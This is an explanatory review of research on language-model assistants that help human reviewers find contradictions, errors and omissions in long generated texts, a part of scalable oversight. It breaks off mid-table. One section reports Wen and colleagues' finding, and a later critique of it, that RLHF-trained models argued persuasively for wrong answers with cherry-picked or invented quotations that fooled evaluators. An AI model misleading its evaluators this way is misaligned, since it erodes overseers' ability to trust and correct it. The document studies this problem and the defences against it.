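# Using language models to help people judge long generated texts

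## Why people misjudge long texts, and what an assistant can add

AI companies and researchers routinely ask people to judge text written by a language model. A person might score a research report for accuracy or decide whether a summary is faithful to its source article. This person is the reviewer, and the model that wrote the text is the writer model. Reviewers miss a lot when the text is long. A second language model, the assistant, can help by raising flags, which mark places or claims that may be faulty. The reviewer still makes the final judgement.

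A reviewer might have to score the accuracy of a report of several thousand words on a new drug that lists 240 patients in the main trial on page 2 and 420 on page 11. Slips like this are a known weakness of long machine-written text. *Lost in Stories*, by Li, Guo and colleagues, describes a test for this problem in long stories, where models often contradict details they set down earlier.

To score the report properly, the reviewer has to remember "240" for nine pages, check the published trial to see which number, if either, is right, notice any important omissions, and combine all of this into one score. People have trouble with each of these steps.

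### Remembering, comparing, noticing what is absent

It is hard to remember a text well enough to notice when it contradicts itself. In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) gave people texts of about fifteen sentences and asked them to say whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. In one text, the characters see some men playing a card game, and after about seventy words of unrelated background, the men are playing chess. Across three experiments, participants missed 40% or more of the contradictions, even though finding them was the whole task and Frick and Schüler had already excluded 37 people from the first experiment for failing attention checks. Participants missed nearly half in an earlier experiment by Singer and colleagues, which Frick and Schüler were replicating.

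Readers do seem to notice the contradiction at some level. Singer and colleagues found that people read the contradictory sentence in these same texts more slowly, yet often rated it consistent when asked. One account in reading research is that readers match each new sentence against memory by a rough overlap of features, and move on once the text feels coherent enough. On this account, two conflicting patient counts are easy to miss because they have so many features in common. A real reviewer can scroll back to page 2, but will do so only if something prompts them to.

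People can misjudge whether a text is faithful to its source even when both are short. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) collected 96 model-written summaries of amateur short stories that averaged under 800 words. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, called 97% of the summaries faithful, while workers on Upwork, a freelancing site, called 64% faithful. The researchers then had three Upwork annotators check every summary sentence by sentence, had three of the paper's own authors label the set separately, and tried a third method with model assistance. After merging the results and removing false alarms, they judged only 36 of the 96 summaries faithful.

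The sentence-by-sentence annotators caught 35 of the 60 faulty ones. They also agreed with each other almost perfectly (a Fleiss kappa of 0.85, where 1 is complete agreement). This would normally be taken as proof that the labels were good, but annotators can also agree because they all missed the same thing. The authors did better, though before discussion all three gave the same label only 46% of the time.

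When a text omits something it should say, there is no suspicious sentence for a reviewer to check. Every line of the drug report may be true even if it never mentions that a third of the patients dropped out. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to know the source well enough to expect the dropout figure. Most of the evidence about human labels doesn't cover omissions, because annotators in faithfulness studies like *STORYSUMM* only judge whether what the summary contains is correct.

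### One wrong sentence among many good ones

A reviewer who spots the wrong patient count and finds no other errors still has to decide whether the report is accurate. Under the definition most summarisation benchmarks use, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0, the label for the whole text is the lowest score. Sentences scored 1, 1 and 0 therefore give 0, but a tired reader could easily judge by something closer to their mean, 0.67, and call the text faithful.

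Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested which of the two rules human labels follow. Most benchmarks have only one human label per summary, so they got sentence-level scores from five open-weight language models acting as judges. For each benchmark, they then compared how well the human label correlates with the minimum of a judge's scores and with the mean. If people apply the strict rule and the judge never errs, the human label equals the minimum, so that correlation is 1 and the correlation with the mean is lower. If the correlation with the mean is as high or higher, people are not applying the strict rule.

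However, judges make mistakes, and one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 while barely changing the mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore derived how high a judge's error rate can be before the comparison stops working, and labelled 492 sentences by hand to measure the actual rates. On the two benchmarks where a limit applies, every estimate was below it, but some of the confidence intervals in the appendix extend above it, so the correlations are only suggestive. The mean beat the minimum for all five judges on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two.

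Checking individual sentences gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues selected summaries that had a human label of "faithful" but contained at least one sentence that all five judges had flagged. For up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark, an annotator compared each of those sentences with the source document and marked it faithful, unfaithful or unclear. The annotator could not see the models' outputs or the original human label.

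| Benchmark | Sentences per summary (mean) | Share of human-"faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval (summaries) | 3.6 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Added up, that is 61 of 78 sentences confirmed, 11 unclear, and only 6 where the judges were plainly wrong.

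The table's results call for some caution. The annotators were the paper's authors, and they were asked to judge only sentences that all five judges had flagged, so hiding the flags can't have concealed much. The 40% for AggreFact-Other comes from a collection largely of question answers and similar material, which the sentence splitter often chopped into fragments. HaluEval's "faithful" items are the original reference summaries of news articles, so that label seems to reflect a text's origin more than any reader's judgment of it. DiverSumm has the longest summaries and is the closest of the four to the drug report, but it contributes only ten sentences. On the other hand, requiring all five judges to agree is strict and will miss real errors that three or four of them caught.

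The existence of the bias seems well supported, but its size in long texts is mostly unknown. Zhang and colleagues also found it within single sentences. When they split each sentence into its separate claims and repeated the analysis, the same preference for the mean appeared in all ten comparisons. In a manual check of 20 sentences that people had called faithful but all five judges had faulted, 9 contained a real error. One, a smaller version of the patient-count problem, cited Resolution 20-0386 where the source had 21-0386.

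### How researchers usually collect these judgements

Even experts have difficulty judging long texts. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that PhD-level specialists working unaided correctly judged only 60.8% of test claims from research reports in their own fields. Simple preferences aren't very stable either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. On some trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed 9% of the swaps, which suggests that their preferences were weak, though it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong.

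Papers that use people to evaluate long generated texts often report too little for readers to tell whether careful study design made up for some of these problems. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 such papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. They checked each for 20 details a reader would need to interpret or repeat the evaluation, and the median paper reported 7. About half gave the annotators' guidelines, 46% reported how far the annotators agreed, and 6% described filtering out low-quality responses. The most common number of annotators was three. None of the papers used a power analysis, the standard way to calculate how many samples a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

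These figures count only what researchers reported, and some presumably did more. But Mei and colleagues counted any mention, however thin, and a reader deciding whether to trust a published human score has only the write-up to go on. Given the near-perfect agreement in *STORYSUMM*, agreement figures should also reassure readers less than they usually do.

### Wen et al. (2024): persuasive wrong answers

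A related worry is that training makes writer models better at producing text whose flaws reviewers miss. The training method at issue is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the writer model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Training therefore does not discourage flaws that reviewers fail to notice.

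Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with small models of the time. In their main task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and argued for its answer. Human evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right, much less time than most people need to read the passage once.

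After a model was trained with a reward model based on general human preferences, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though its correctness barely changed. Their error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. With a reward model built for the task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Evaluators used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they weren't putting in less effort, but the model's arguments had changed. Before training, the model might begin by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which is easy to catch. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and supported it with cherry-picked or invented quotations that looked authoritative.

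The paper presented this as something ordinary training produces unprompted, but that claim has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, posted in December 2025. They found that the training pipeline had cut the stories so short that around 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from the remaining text, and that the reward model never saw the story. Under those conditions, training could not teach the model to answer such questions correctly, but it could still teach it to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. That pattern did not return when they truncated the stories again but kept the newer model, so the original result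 looks fragile.

The critics re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people short of time cannot check long reference texts either.

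The critique weakens the claim about ordinary RLHF and the effect sizes, but not the observation that people with a long source and three minutes accepted wrong answers far more often when the argument was fluent and included quotations. That observation doesn't depend on how the model learned to write that way. Chandna and colleagues themselves still consider the general risk plausible.

### Checking a stated fault is easier than finding it

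All assistance of this kind assumes that checking a fault somebody has pointed out takes less work than finding it. This is obviously true for the drug report. To notice the contradiction, a reader would have to read eleven pages and remember the number of patients given on page 2, but they can check the flag "page 2 has 240 patients, page 11 has 420" by looking at two numbers.

*STORYSUMM* has good examples of errors that readers overlook. In one story, the narrator rejoices that a woman's heart is his, and by the end he has cut it out. The summary describes a man who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day. Annotators who checked the summary sentence by sentence missed the error, which Subbiah and colleagues describe as obvious once pointed out. Their third labelling method relied on this effect by having GPT-4 list possible inconsistencies for each summary. Three new annotators read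 the list, wrote down why they agreed or disagreed with each item, and then judged the summary. They caught 75% of the hard-to-detect faulty summaries, compared with 37.5% for the unaided annotators and 57.5% for Subbiah and colleagues themselves.

The annotators also rejected about 15 of the 36 summaries that were fine. In one case, GPT-4 had objected to a summary that called a character named Hope the victim of a curse. The annotators agreed with the objection because the story says the curse fell on her father, but another line shows that Hope suffers under it too. A quick check can therefore feel conclusive and still be wrong when the line that settles the matter is outside the passage the flag pointed to.

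The assumption is weakest in two situations. The first is when checking a flag requires the whole text. "The report never discusses side effects" takes a second to read, but confirming it means going through every page, which is the work the flag was meant to save. (If it is false, a single quotation may be enough to refute it.) The second is when the reviewer lacks the expertise. If the assistant says the trial used the wrong statistical test, a reviewer who doesn't know the tests can only decide how much to trust the assistant, which leaves the judging to the assistant. Even the patient count is only partly easy to check. Anyone can confirm that the two numbers conflict, but finding out which one is wrong requires the trial paper.

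This work is part of a wider research programme called scalable oversight, or amplified oversight. Ordinary training methods rely on people being able to tell good model behaviour from bad. Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can keep supervising models accurately once the models know more than they do. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, a research scientist at Google DeepMind describes "rater assist", the branch that concerns reviewers. Her team built a fact-checking assistant that searches the web and writes a report for human raters. They are studying whether the raters and the assistant together can match expert fact-checkers, when the assistant alone is weaker than the experts and the raters alone are weaker than the assistant. Other branches break a task into smaller pieces or have two models debate in front of a human judge. Wen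 and colleagues complained in 2024 that most of these methods had never been tested on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones reviewers need help with.

### Forms of help, and how to measure them

An assistant can help the reviewer of a long text in four main ways. It can write a critique that describes a fault, for example that a report gives 240 patients on page 2 and 420 on page 11. It can highlight the two numbers as error spans, often with a rating of how serious the error is. It can fetch evidence, such as the line in the published trial that gives the enrolment. It can also summarize the report so that the reviewer has less to read, but this helps with the patient count only if the summary keeps both numbers.

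The first things to check about a tool that flags faults are its precision, the share of its flags that point to real faults, and its recall, the share of real faults that it flags. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026), domain experts inserted contradictions into long technical documents, and GPT-5, the best model tested, found 64% of them, which is its recall. On 50 research papers, GPT-5 also suggested 196 inconsistencies already present in the originals, and the researchers judged 136 of them to be real, a precision of 69%. The papers' own authors had missed those 136, so an assistant can add a lot to human review. A reviewer working through the list would also have met 60 false alarms, with nothing on the surface to distinguish them from the real errors.

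Reviewers can rely on such a list too much or too little. Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong and so doing worse than they would have done alone. Under-reliance means staying wrong when the assistant is right. Average accuracy can hide both problems. If the assistant is right on most items, the average rises even while reviewers abandon correct judgements on the rest. The DeepMind researcher therefore recommends looking at the two groups of items separately. On items where the assistant is wrong, assisted reviewers should do no worse than unassisted ones. On items where it is right, any accuracy below 100% is a sign that reviewers rejected correct help.

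## How a model finds contradictions and missing content in a long text

The simplest way to have a model flag problems in a report is to paste in the whole report and ask what is wrong with it. A procedure can instead split the report into separate claims, compare them with each other and with the source, and recheck each suspected problem before showing it to the reviewer. This takes more work to build, but the builder can see which steps lose true flags and which produce false ones.

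### The procedure, step by step

In the drug report with 240 patients on page 2 and 420 on page 11, the assistant first splits the text into claims and records the position of each so that the reviewer can find it later. "The main trial enrolled 240 adults at 12 sites" contains two claims, but some systems split text only into whole sentences. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for contradictory rules in workplace policies. The detector splits text at sentence boundaries and drops anything shorter than 15 characters, which is nearly always a heading or a stray number.

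Next, the assistant makes each claim understandable on its own. Page 11 might say only "It enrolled 420", which can't be checked against other claims until the assistant works out what "it" is. So the assistant replaces pronouns with names, uses one name for each thing, and turns "the following spring" into a date. Sami and colleagues use a lighter method, in which a model writes a one-sentence description to put in front of each clause, based on a summary of the document and the two clauses on either side. They measured how often the first 20 search results for a planted contradiction included a correct clause. The descriptions raised this from 74% to 98% in a set of university regulations, but only from 80% to 81% in a local government's policies, so the benefit depends heavily on the documents.

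The third step is to choose which claims to compare, since comparing all of them takes a lot of computation and produces many false flags. The usual tool is an embedding model, which turns each claim into a list of numbers so that claims about similar things are close together. The assistant then keeps only each claim's nearest neighbours. A contradicting claim can fall just outside that group because it uses different words, and later steps can't recover a pair missed here. To catch more of these, Sami and colleagues have a model write an imaginary contradiction of each clause, and they favour candidates that resemble it. On the government policies, this raised the search's success rate from 81% to 88%.

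Checking one chapter at a time would miss contradictions between chapters. In the stories that Li and colleagues examined, contradictory quantities were on average about 24% of the story's length apart, and contradictory geographical details were 31% apart.

The assistant then tests each pair by asking whether both statements can be true of the same thing. A text that reports 240 patients in the main trial and 420 across all trials does not contradict itself. This first test should keep any doubtful pair. *LegalWiz* (2025), a system for legal documents, saves money by running a small classifier first and passing only apparent contradictions and uncertain pairs to a language model. Such classifiers are not accurate enough to make the final decision. When Sami and colleagues let one do so on the university regulations, 34% of its flags were right, compared with 88% for GPT-5.1 reading the candidates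 in context.

To check the report against its source, the assistant fetches the passages of the trial paper closest to each claim and judges whether they support it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on papers written by AI research agents, points out that merely finding the number somewhere in the source isn't enough, because a real number attached to the wrong thing would pass that check. For example, the trial paper might well contain "420", but as the number of people screened.

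The assistant rechecks each remaining pair with the surrounding text restored, because a phrase such as "across both trials" in the sentence before the 420 could explain the difference. Then it merges duplicates. If the report gives 240 in three places and 420 in two, there are six conflicting pairs but only one fault. Finally, it ranks the remaining possible faults by how serious each would be and how confident it is, and shows the reviewer both quotations for each.

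### Why most flags start out false

A report of this length could easily contain 300 claims, which form 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 distinct pairs. Keeping ten neighbours per claim leaves at most 3,000 pairs, and fewer once the assistant removes duplicates, which occur when two claims are each other's neighbours.

Suppose 6 of the 3,000 pairs are real contradictions, and the first test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would raise 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 true flags and 2,994 × 0.02 ≈ 60 false ones. The reviewer would get about eleven false flags for every true one, a precision of about 8%. Without the neighbour step, there would be almost 900 false flags.

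A second check that keeps 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones would leave about 4.9 true and 6 false flags. Precision would rise to 45%, and recall would fall from 90% to 81%. This assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's, but the same model rereading the same two sentences will probably make the same mistakes. If half of the false flags got through, precision would be only 14%.

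The assumed rates are fairly realistic. Sami and colleagues ran their system on 1,755 clauses from the government policies, in which they had planted 100 contradictions. The search step cut the possible pairs of clauses from about 1.5 million to 31,000.

| Stage | Worked example: true / false | Sami and colleagues: true / false |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs to test | 6 / 2,994 | at most 100 / about 31,000 |
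| Flags after the first test | 5.4 / 60 | 92 / 214 |
| Flags after the second check | 4.9 / 6 | 76 / 5 |
| Final precision | 45% | 94% |

The second check did far better than the worked example, and much of the improvement came from restoring the context. When GPT-5.1 rechecked the same pairs without the surrounding clauses, 29 false flags remained instead of 5. The most common false flag reported a contradiction between a general rule and a clause elsewhere, even though the exception was stated right next to the rule. Including the context reduced recall somewhat, since the version without it kept more true flags, 81.

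The 94% slightly overstates how well the system did, because Sami and colleagues left out another 184 candidates that paired a planted clause with an unrelated real one. They treated these as by-products of the planting. But the system also found real contradictions that nobody had planted. For example, one university policy requires people to report discrimination on the "Equal Opportunity Report Form", while another requires a different form.

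### One long call instead

Sami and colleagues also tried simply giving two models, Mistral-Large and Llama-4-Maverick, each whole policy document and asking for every contradiction in it. Recall was above 90%, but precision was below 14%, with seven or eight false flags for each true one.

Stronger models with better instructions do much better. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were wrong numbers, faulty mathematics, misreported citations, and general problems ranging from typos to an abstract that contradicts the body. A typical numerical error swapped two digits, such as 420 for 240. Some systems read the paper in one call, with either a one-sentence prompt or a 978-line one. Claude Code, a coding agent, could also run programs and fetch papers.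 Skepthical, the researchers' own system, always runs four specialist modules, which use code to check numbers and read the cited papers.

Share of planted errors found, astrophysics / machine learning:

| System | Numbers | Mathematics | Citations | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call, short prompt | 13% / 4% | 2% / 11% | 4% / 0% | 27% / 29% | 12% / 11% |
| GPT-5.5, one call, short prompt | 80% / 80% | 74% / 78% | 22% / 29% | 67% / 69% | 61% / 64% |
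| GPT-5.5, one call, long prompt | 80% / 91% | 76% / 91% | 18% / 58% | 73% / 84% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 91% / 87% | 71% / 71% | 27% / 60% | 56% / 76% | 61% / 73% |
| Skepthical | 80% / 91% | 74% / 78% | 47% / 53% | 82% / 84% | 71% / 77% |

The choice of model matters most here. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found a share of the errors about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini did. The elaborate system beat a single call to GPT-5.5 on astrophysics, but there was no statistically significant difference between them on machine learning. A shortened version of the long prompt closed most of the astrophysics gap. These models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones probably do better.

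False flags were also rarer than expected from the base-rate arithmetic. On untouched copies of the papers, under 10% of most systems' flags were clearly wrong, though for single calls with the long prompt the figure ranged from 3% to 23%. Automated checks and panels of models decided which flags were wrong, and doubtful cases did not count. The arithmetic doesn't apply directly because a model reading a whole paper reports a few problems instead of judging each of 3,000 pairs. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt raised 69 flags across the 15 untouched machine-learning papers, fewer than five per paper.

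With a single call, nobody can tell which comparisons the model made. If it returns no flag about patient numbers, the model may have compared page 2 with page 11 and found no conflict, or it may never have compared them. The step-by-step procedure keeps a log that shows whether the model compared them and what it concluded. A model may also skip optional steps. Claude Code could have fetched the cited papers but never did. Skepthical was required to fetch them, and on astrophysics it found 47% of the citation errors, compared with 27% for Claude Code.

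A single call that reads the full text can find contradictions that pairwise comparison can't. Suppose the report lists 240 patients in the trial, 130 on the drug and 130 on placebo. These numbers conflict only when all three are considered together. It makes sense to combine the methods, as *sciwrite-lint* (2026) does for scientific manuscripts. It uses fixed rules to find problems such as dangling references, compares sections in pairs, and gives a model the full paper to check, for example, whether totals match their parts or the sample size changes between sections.

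A more elaborate check does not necessarily produce better flags. Sami and colleagues tried adding search tools, several rounds of calls and debates between models to their second check, but none of these beat reading each pair once with five clauses of context on either side.

### How much current models catch

Swapped digits are among the easiest errors to find. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models plant conceptual errors that undermine a machine-learning paper's main claims, then asked five models to list up to ten suspect passages in order of importance. The best model, GPT-5, listed the planted error in 39.1% of the 713 altered papers and ranked it first in 9.0%. A reviewer who read only the top three passages would have seen the error in 19.2% of papers. Xi and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by discarding any error that the model that planted it could find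 again.

Weaker models can miss even plain contradictions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions, mostly by changing one statement and leaving the evidence against it in place. Two older open-weight models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Telling the models to check the abstract's numbers against the results and tables raised this to 22.2%. That instruction is easy to add, so there is little reason to leave it out.

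Length is only part of what makes contradictions hard for a model to find. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of cancer research papers, models missed most of the contradictions that a human evaluator had found in the full text. When given only the passages involved, all the models still missed one contradiction, about which mouse models a paper had used. The models also found several contradictions that the human had missed.

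For stories, the results depend a lot on the date and the method. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) planted plot holes in fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words and asked models whether each tale contained one. Almost every model of that time did little better than guessing, and extra reasoning didn't help. A year later, Li and colleagues got better results with a procedure that extracts suspicious passages by category, compares them in pairs and quotes the evidence. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it found 55.0% of 1,000 planted errors with a precision of 88.4%. Two professional web novelists found 17.1%, but that score is easy to beat because they were paid a dollar per story and finished 200 stories in two days.

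An overall score is a poor substitute for flags on specific problems. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a test in which five numbers in a paper's text contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten model-written reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the scores barely fell. Some of those reviews may have repeated a number without noticing the contradiction, but either way, someone who saw only the score would have had little sign of the errors.

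All of these rates come from planted errors, largely because people agree poorly about where natural errors are. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had crowd workers and models mark error spans in short hotel summaries. They measured agreement with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. When any overlap between two spans counted as a match, the two groups of people agreed with each other at 0.28 on shorter hotel descriptions and 0.34 on longer ones. GPT-4o agreed with people at 0.19 to 0.29, and Gemma 3, a smaller open-weight model, at 0.16 to 0.23. When the error type also had to match, every figure fell to 0.20 or less.

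GPT-4o marked far too much text as errors, while o3-mini marked very little but was usually right. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that models are unreliable at this task, which seems fair for those models. But the human annotators were a poor standard for comparison. Only 24% of them passed the attention checks, and company experts found no error in slightly over half of a sample of the marked spans. On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with people's about as much as people's marks overlapped with each other's.

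### Missing content

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models detect missing content in the notes that AI scribes draft from recorded medical consultations. In three published audits, missing content made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. The usual safeguard is a judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and gives a verdict or a score.

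Fox and colleagues needed notes with known gaps to test judges. All 98 doctors' notes they checked differed from the transcript in some important way, so they could not use doctors' notes as the standard. Instead, they listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and made 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had something added or altered in the other 202.

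The study tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and it was asked once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean copy, with ties counting half, so that guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was missing content.

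In practice a judge has no clean copy to compare a note with, which makes the task harder still. The best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of the notes that lacked a fact and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be noise. The yes-or-no judges that were also told to look for gaps flagged 40–42% of the flawed notes, but also 32% of the clean ones. New wording, more votes and automatic prompt optimisation mostly raised or lowered the share of notes the judges flagged, flawed and clean alike.

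Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" doesn't point the model to anything specific to check. The judge can take an invented symptom from the generated text and search the transcript for it, but to find a missing allergy, it has to start from the transcript. Omissions may not be harder than other errors for human reviewers to catch. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of planted errors, both when something was missing and when something was wrong.

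A model finds missing content better when it first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks whether the note contains each one. On 151 pairs set aside for testing, this method reached 0.79 on missing content, against 0.57 for an ordinary scoring judge. When that judge was given the same kind of list but still asked for one overall score, it reached 0.63. The list therefore accounts for 0.06 of the 0.22 gain, and the separate answer for each fact accounts for the rest. Letting the ordinary judge reason at length before answering raised it to 0.67.

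For the drug report, the assistant would list "a third of the patients dropped out" from the trial paper and then check whether the report includes it. But a good report leaves out most of its source. A simple version of the method, which checked about 62 facts per consultation and required all of them, flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. Averaging the answers doesn't work either, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Fox and colleagues got usable results by having a model grade each fact's importance first, then flagging a note only if it lacked a critical fact.

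That rule caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single call with a long reasoning budget, prompted to list the facts and then check them, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost. But the single call flags a note only by scoring it below ten, while the longer procedure identifies the missing fact, such as a clindamycin allergy.

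Two results suggest that the procedure doesn't win just because it resembles the way Fox and colleagues built the test. The simple 62-fact version, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, separated flawed from clean notes just as well on the same pairs. A doctor also reviewed ten notes where the procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the procedure every time. However, the doctor was one of the paper's authors, and no outside clinician has checked whether these gaps would count as documentation failures.

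The method still misses most of the faulty notes, including nearly all of one kind. In 57 of the test pairs, the main statement of a fact was gone but a restatement survived elsewhere in the note. The importance rule caught none of these, and the single call caught four. Although such a note arguably isn't missing anything, the surviving mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor looking for the examination findings, say, might not see it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

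Thresholds set on artificial pairs also failed on 261 real notes from commercial products. The single call flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed gap, but also 44.2% of those in which an earlier audit had confirmed no error. With a new threshold, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a gap, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The fact-by-fact procedure, which looks for missing facts, was worse than all eight ordinary judges at noticing added or altered content, so an assistant needs both kinds of check.

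### Should the assistant be the writer model?

Using the writer model as the assistant is convenient, but it may lack the knowledge to detect its own mistakes, and it may be biased toward text it wrote. Either problem would leave the reviewer with fewer flags and no way of knowing why, whereas the reviewer can at least see false flags.

There is little direct evidence on whether a checker misses more errors in text by models from its own company. In the stories that Li and colleagues tested, the checker o4-mini found the fewest contradictions in those by GPT-5, which comes from the same company. It found 0.11 per 10,000 words, against 0.31 for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 may just write more consistent stories. Li and colleagues validated the checker on errors planted in stories by a Qwen model, so that test doesn't show whether it misses more errors in GPT-5's.

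Xi and colleagues' results come closer to a comparison, because both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro planted errors and then searched for them. GPT-5 found 44.0% of Gemini's errors and 30.9% of its own. Every other model also did worse on GPT-5's errors (DeepSeek's model fell from 39.3% to 28.3%), so the gap is not good evidence that GPT-5 has a blind spot for its own errors. GPT-5 still found more of its own errors than any other model did, even though the filter that removed errors the planting model could find should have put it at a disadvantage. That is mildly reassuring, but planting an error on purpose is quite different from making one out of ignorance.

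The evidence is better that different models miss different things. In Alharbi's study, one model caught 36% of the conflicting numbers in text-only papers and the other caught 1%. Skepthical, which uses models from three companies, found 82% of the general errors in astrophysics papers, compared with 56% for Claude Code. It also makes more model calls, so Zubeldia and colleagues don't credit the mix of models alone. Given the 50-point gap between models on the same prompt, it would be a mistake to replace a strong checker that wrote the text with a weak one that didn't.

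If a second strong model is available, the second check is a good place to use it. The jump in precision from 8% to 45% depends on the two checks making different mistakes, which is more likely with a model from another company than with the same model asked twice. In the second check, the other model can remove false flags but can't recover contradictions the first model missed, so it is worth running on the full text as well, at least on a sample.

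Changing the model helps less with missing content. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their eight designs with a Gemini model as the judge. It scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content, but 0.55 and 0.68 on missing content.

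## Written critiques: what reviewers find with a list of possible faults

An assistant that finds most of the faults in a report is useful only if the reviewer accepts its correct critiques, rejects the wrong ones and still looks for whatever it missed. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from two OpenAI experiments, one from 2022 that used summaries and one from 2024 that used mostly computer code. In both, people with a list of critiques reported more faults than people without one, but it is much less clear that they judged the texts better.

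### Saunders et al. (2022): critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked with topic-based summaries, which cover only one aspect of a text. One task was to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king called Steve. The summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft.

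The researchers trained a GPT-3-style model on human examples to write summaries, detect whether a summary had a flaw, write critiques, and predict whether a person would find a critique helpful. The model that assisted reviewers was therefore also the one that wrote summaries.

The main experiment used passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Contractors acting as reviewers wrote down every criticism of a summary they could think of and rated the summary from 1 to 7, with no time limit. In the assisted condition, they also saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, sorted by the model's own helpfulness score. Reviewers could click a button to copy a critique into their answer and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

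Each task came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote an honest one and a misleading one with a deliberate flaw that was serious but hard to notice. Six people each reviewed one summary, three with help and three without.

Assisted reviewers wrote about 50% more critiques, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries and gave a mean rating of 4.9, compared with 54% and 5.6 for unaided reviewers. They found more serious faults and more inaccuracies, but the largest increases were in minor critiques and in critiques about missing content. A summary of a few sentences leaves out most of its passage, so a reviewer can nearly always criticise it for omitting something.

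Reviewers with the list took slightly longer than unaided reviewers because they produced more critiques, at about a minute per extra critique. They also seem to have written only about half as many critiques themselves. Their total was about 50% higher than that of unaided reviewers, but the number they took from the list was about equal to the unaided total. Some of the critiques they didn't write were presumably on the list already, but others may have been about faults they never looked for.

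In an earlier trial with shorter lists, reviewers wrote 0.74 critiques per summary in 6.3 minutes without help, 1.06 in 5.8 minutes with four model critiques, and 1.31 in 6.3 minutes with eight. The half-minute saved with four critiques is within the noise. Adding supporting quotations to each critique saved a little under a minute, and highlighting the phrases that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much.

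### Real help or mere acceptance?

A reviewer who clicked "use" on every suggestion would also produce more critiques and lower ratings, even if every suggestion were wrong. The misleading summaries help rule out this explanation. Their writers had recorded the intended flaw before any reviewer saw the text, so accepting a false critique could not count as finding it. The writers also judged whether each of the reviewers' other critiques was valid.

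| Misleading summaries | Unaided | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
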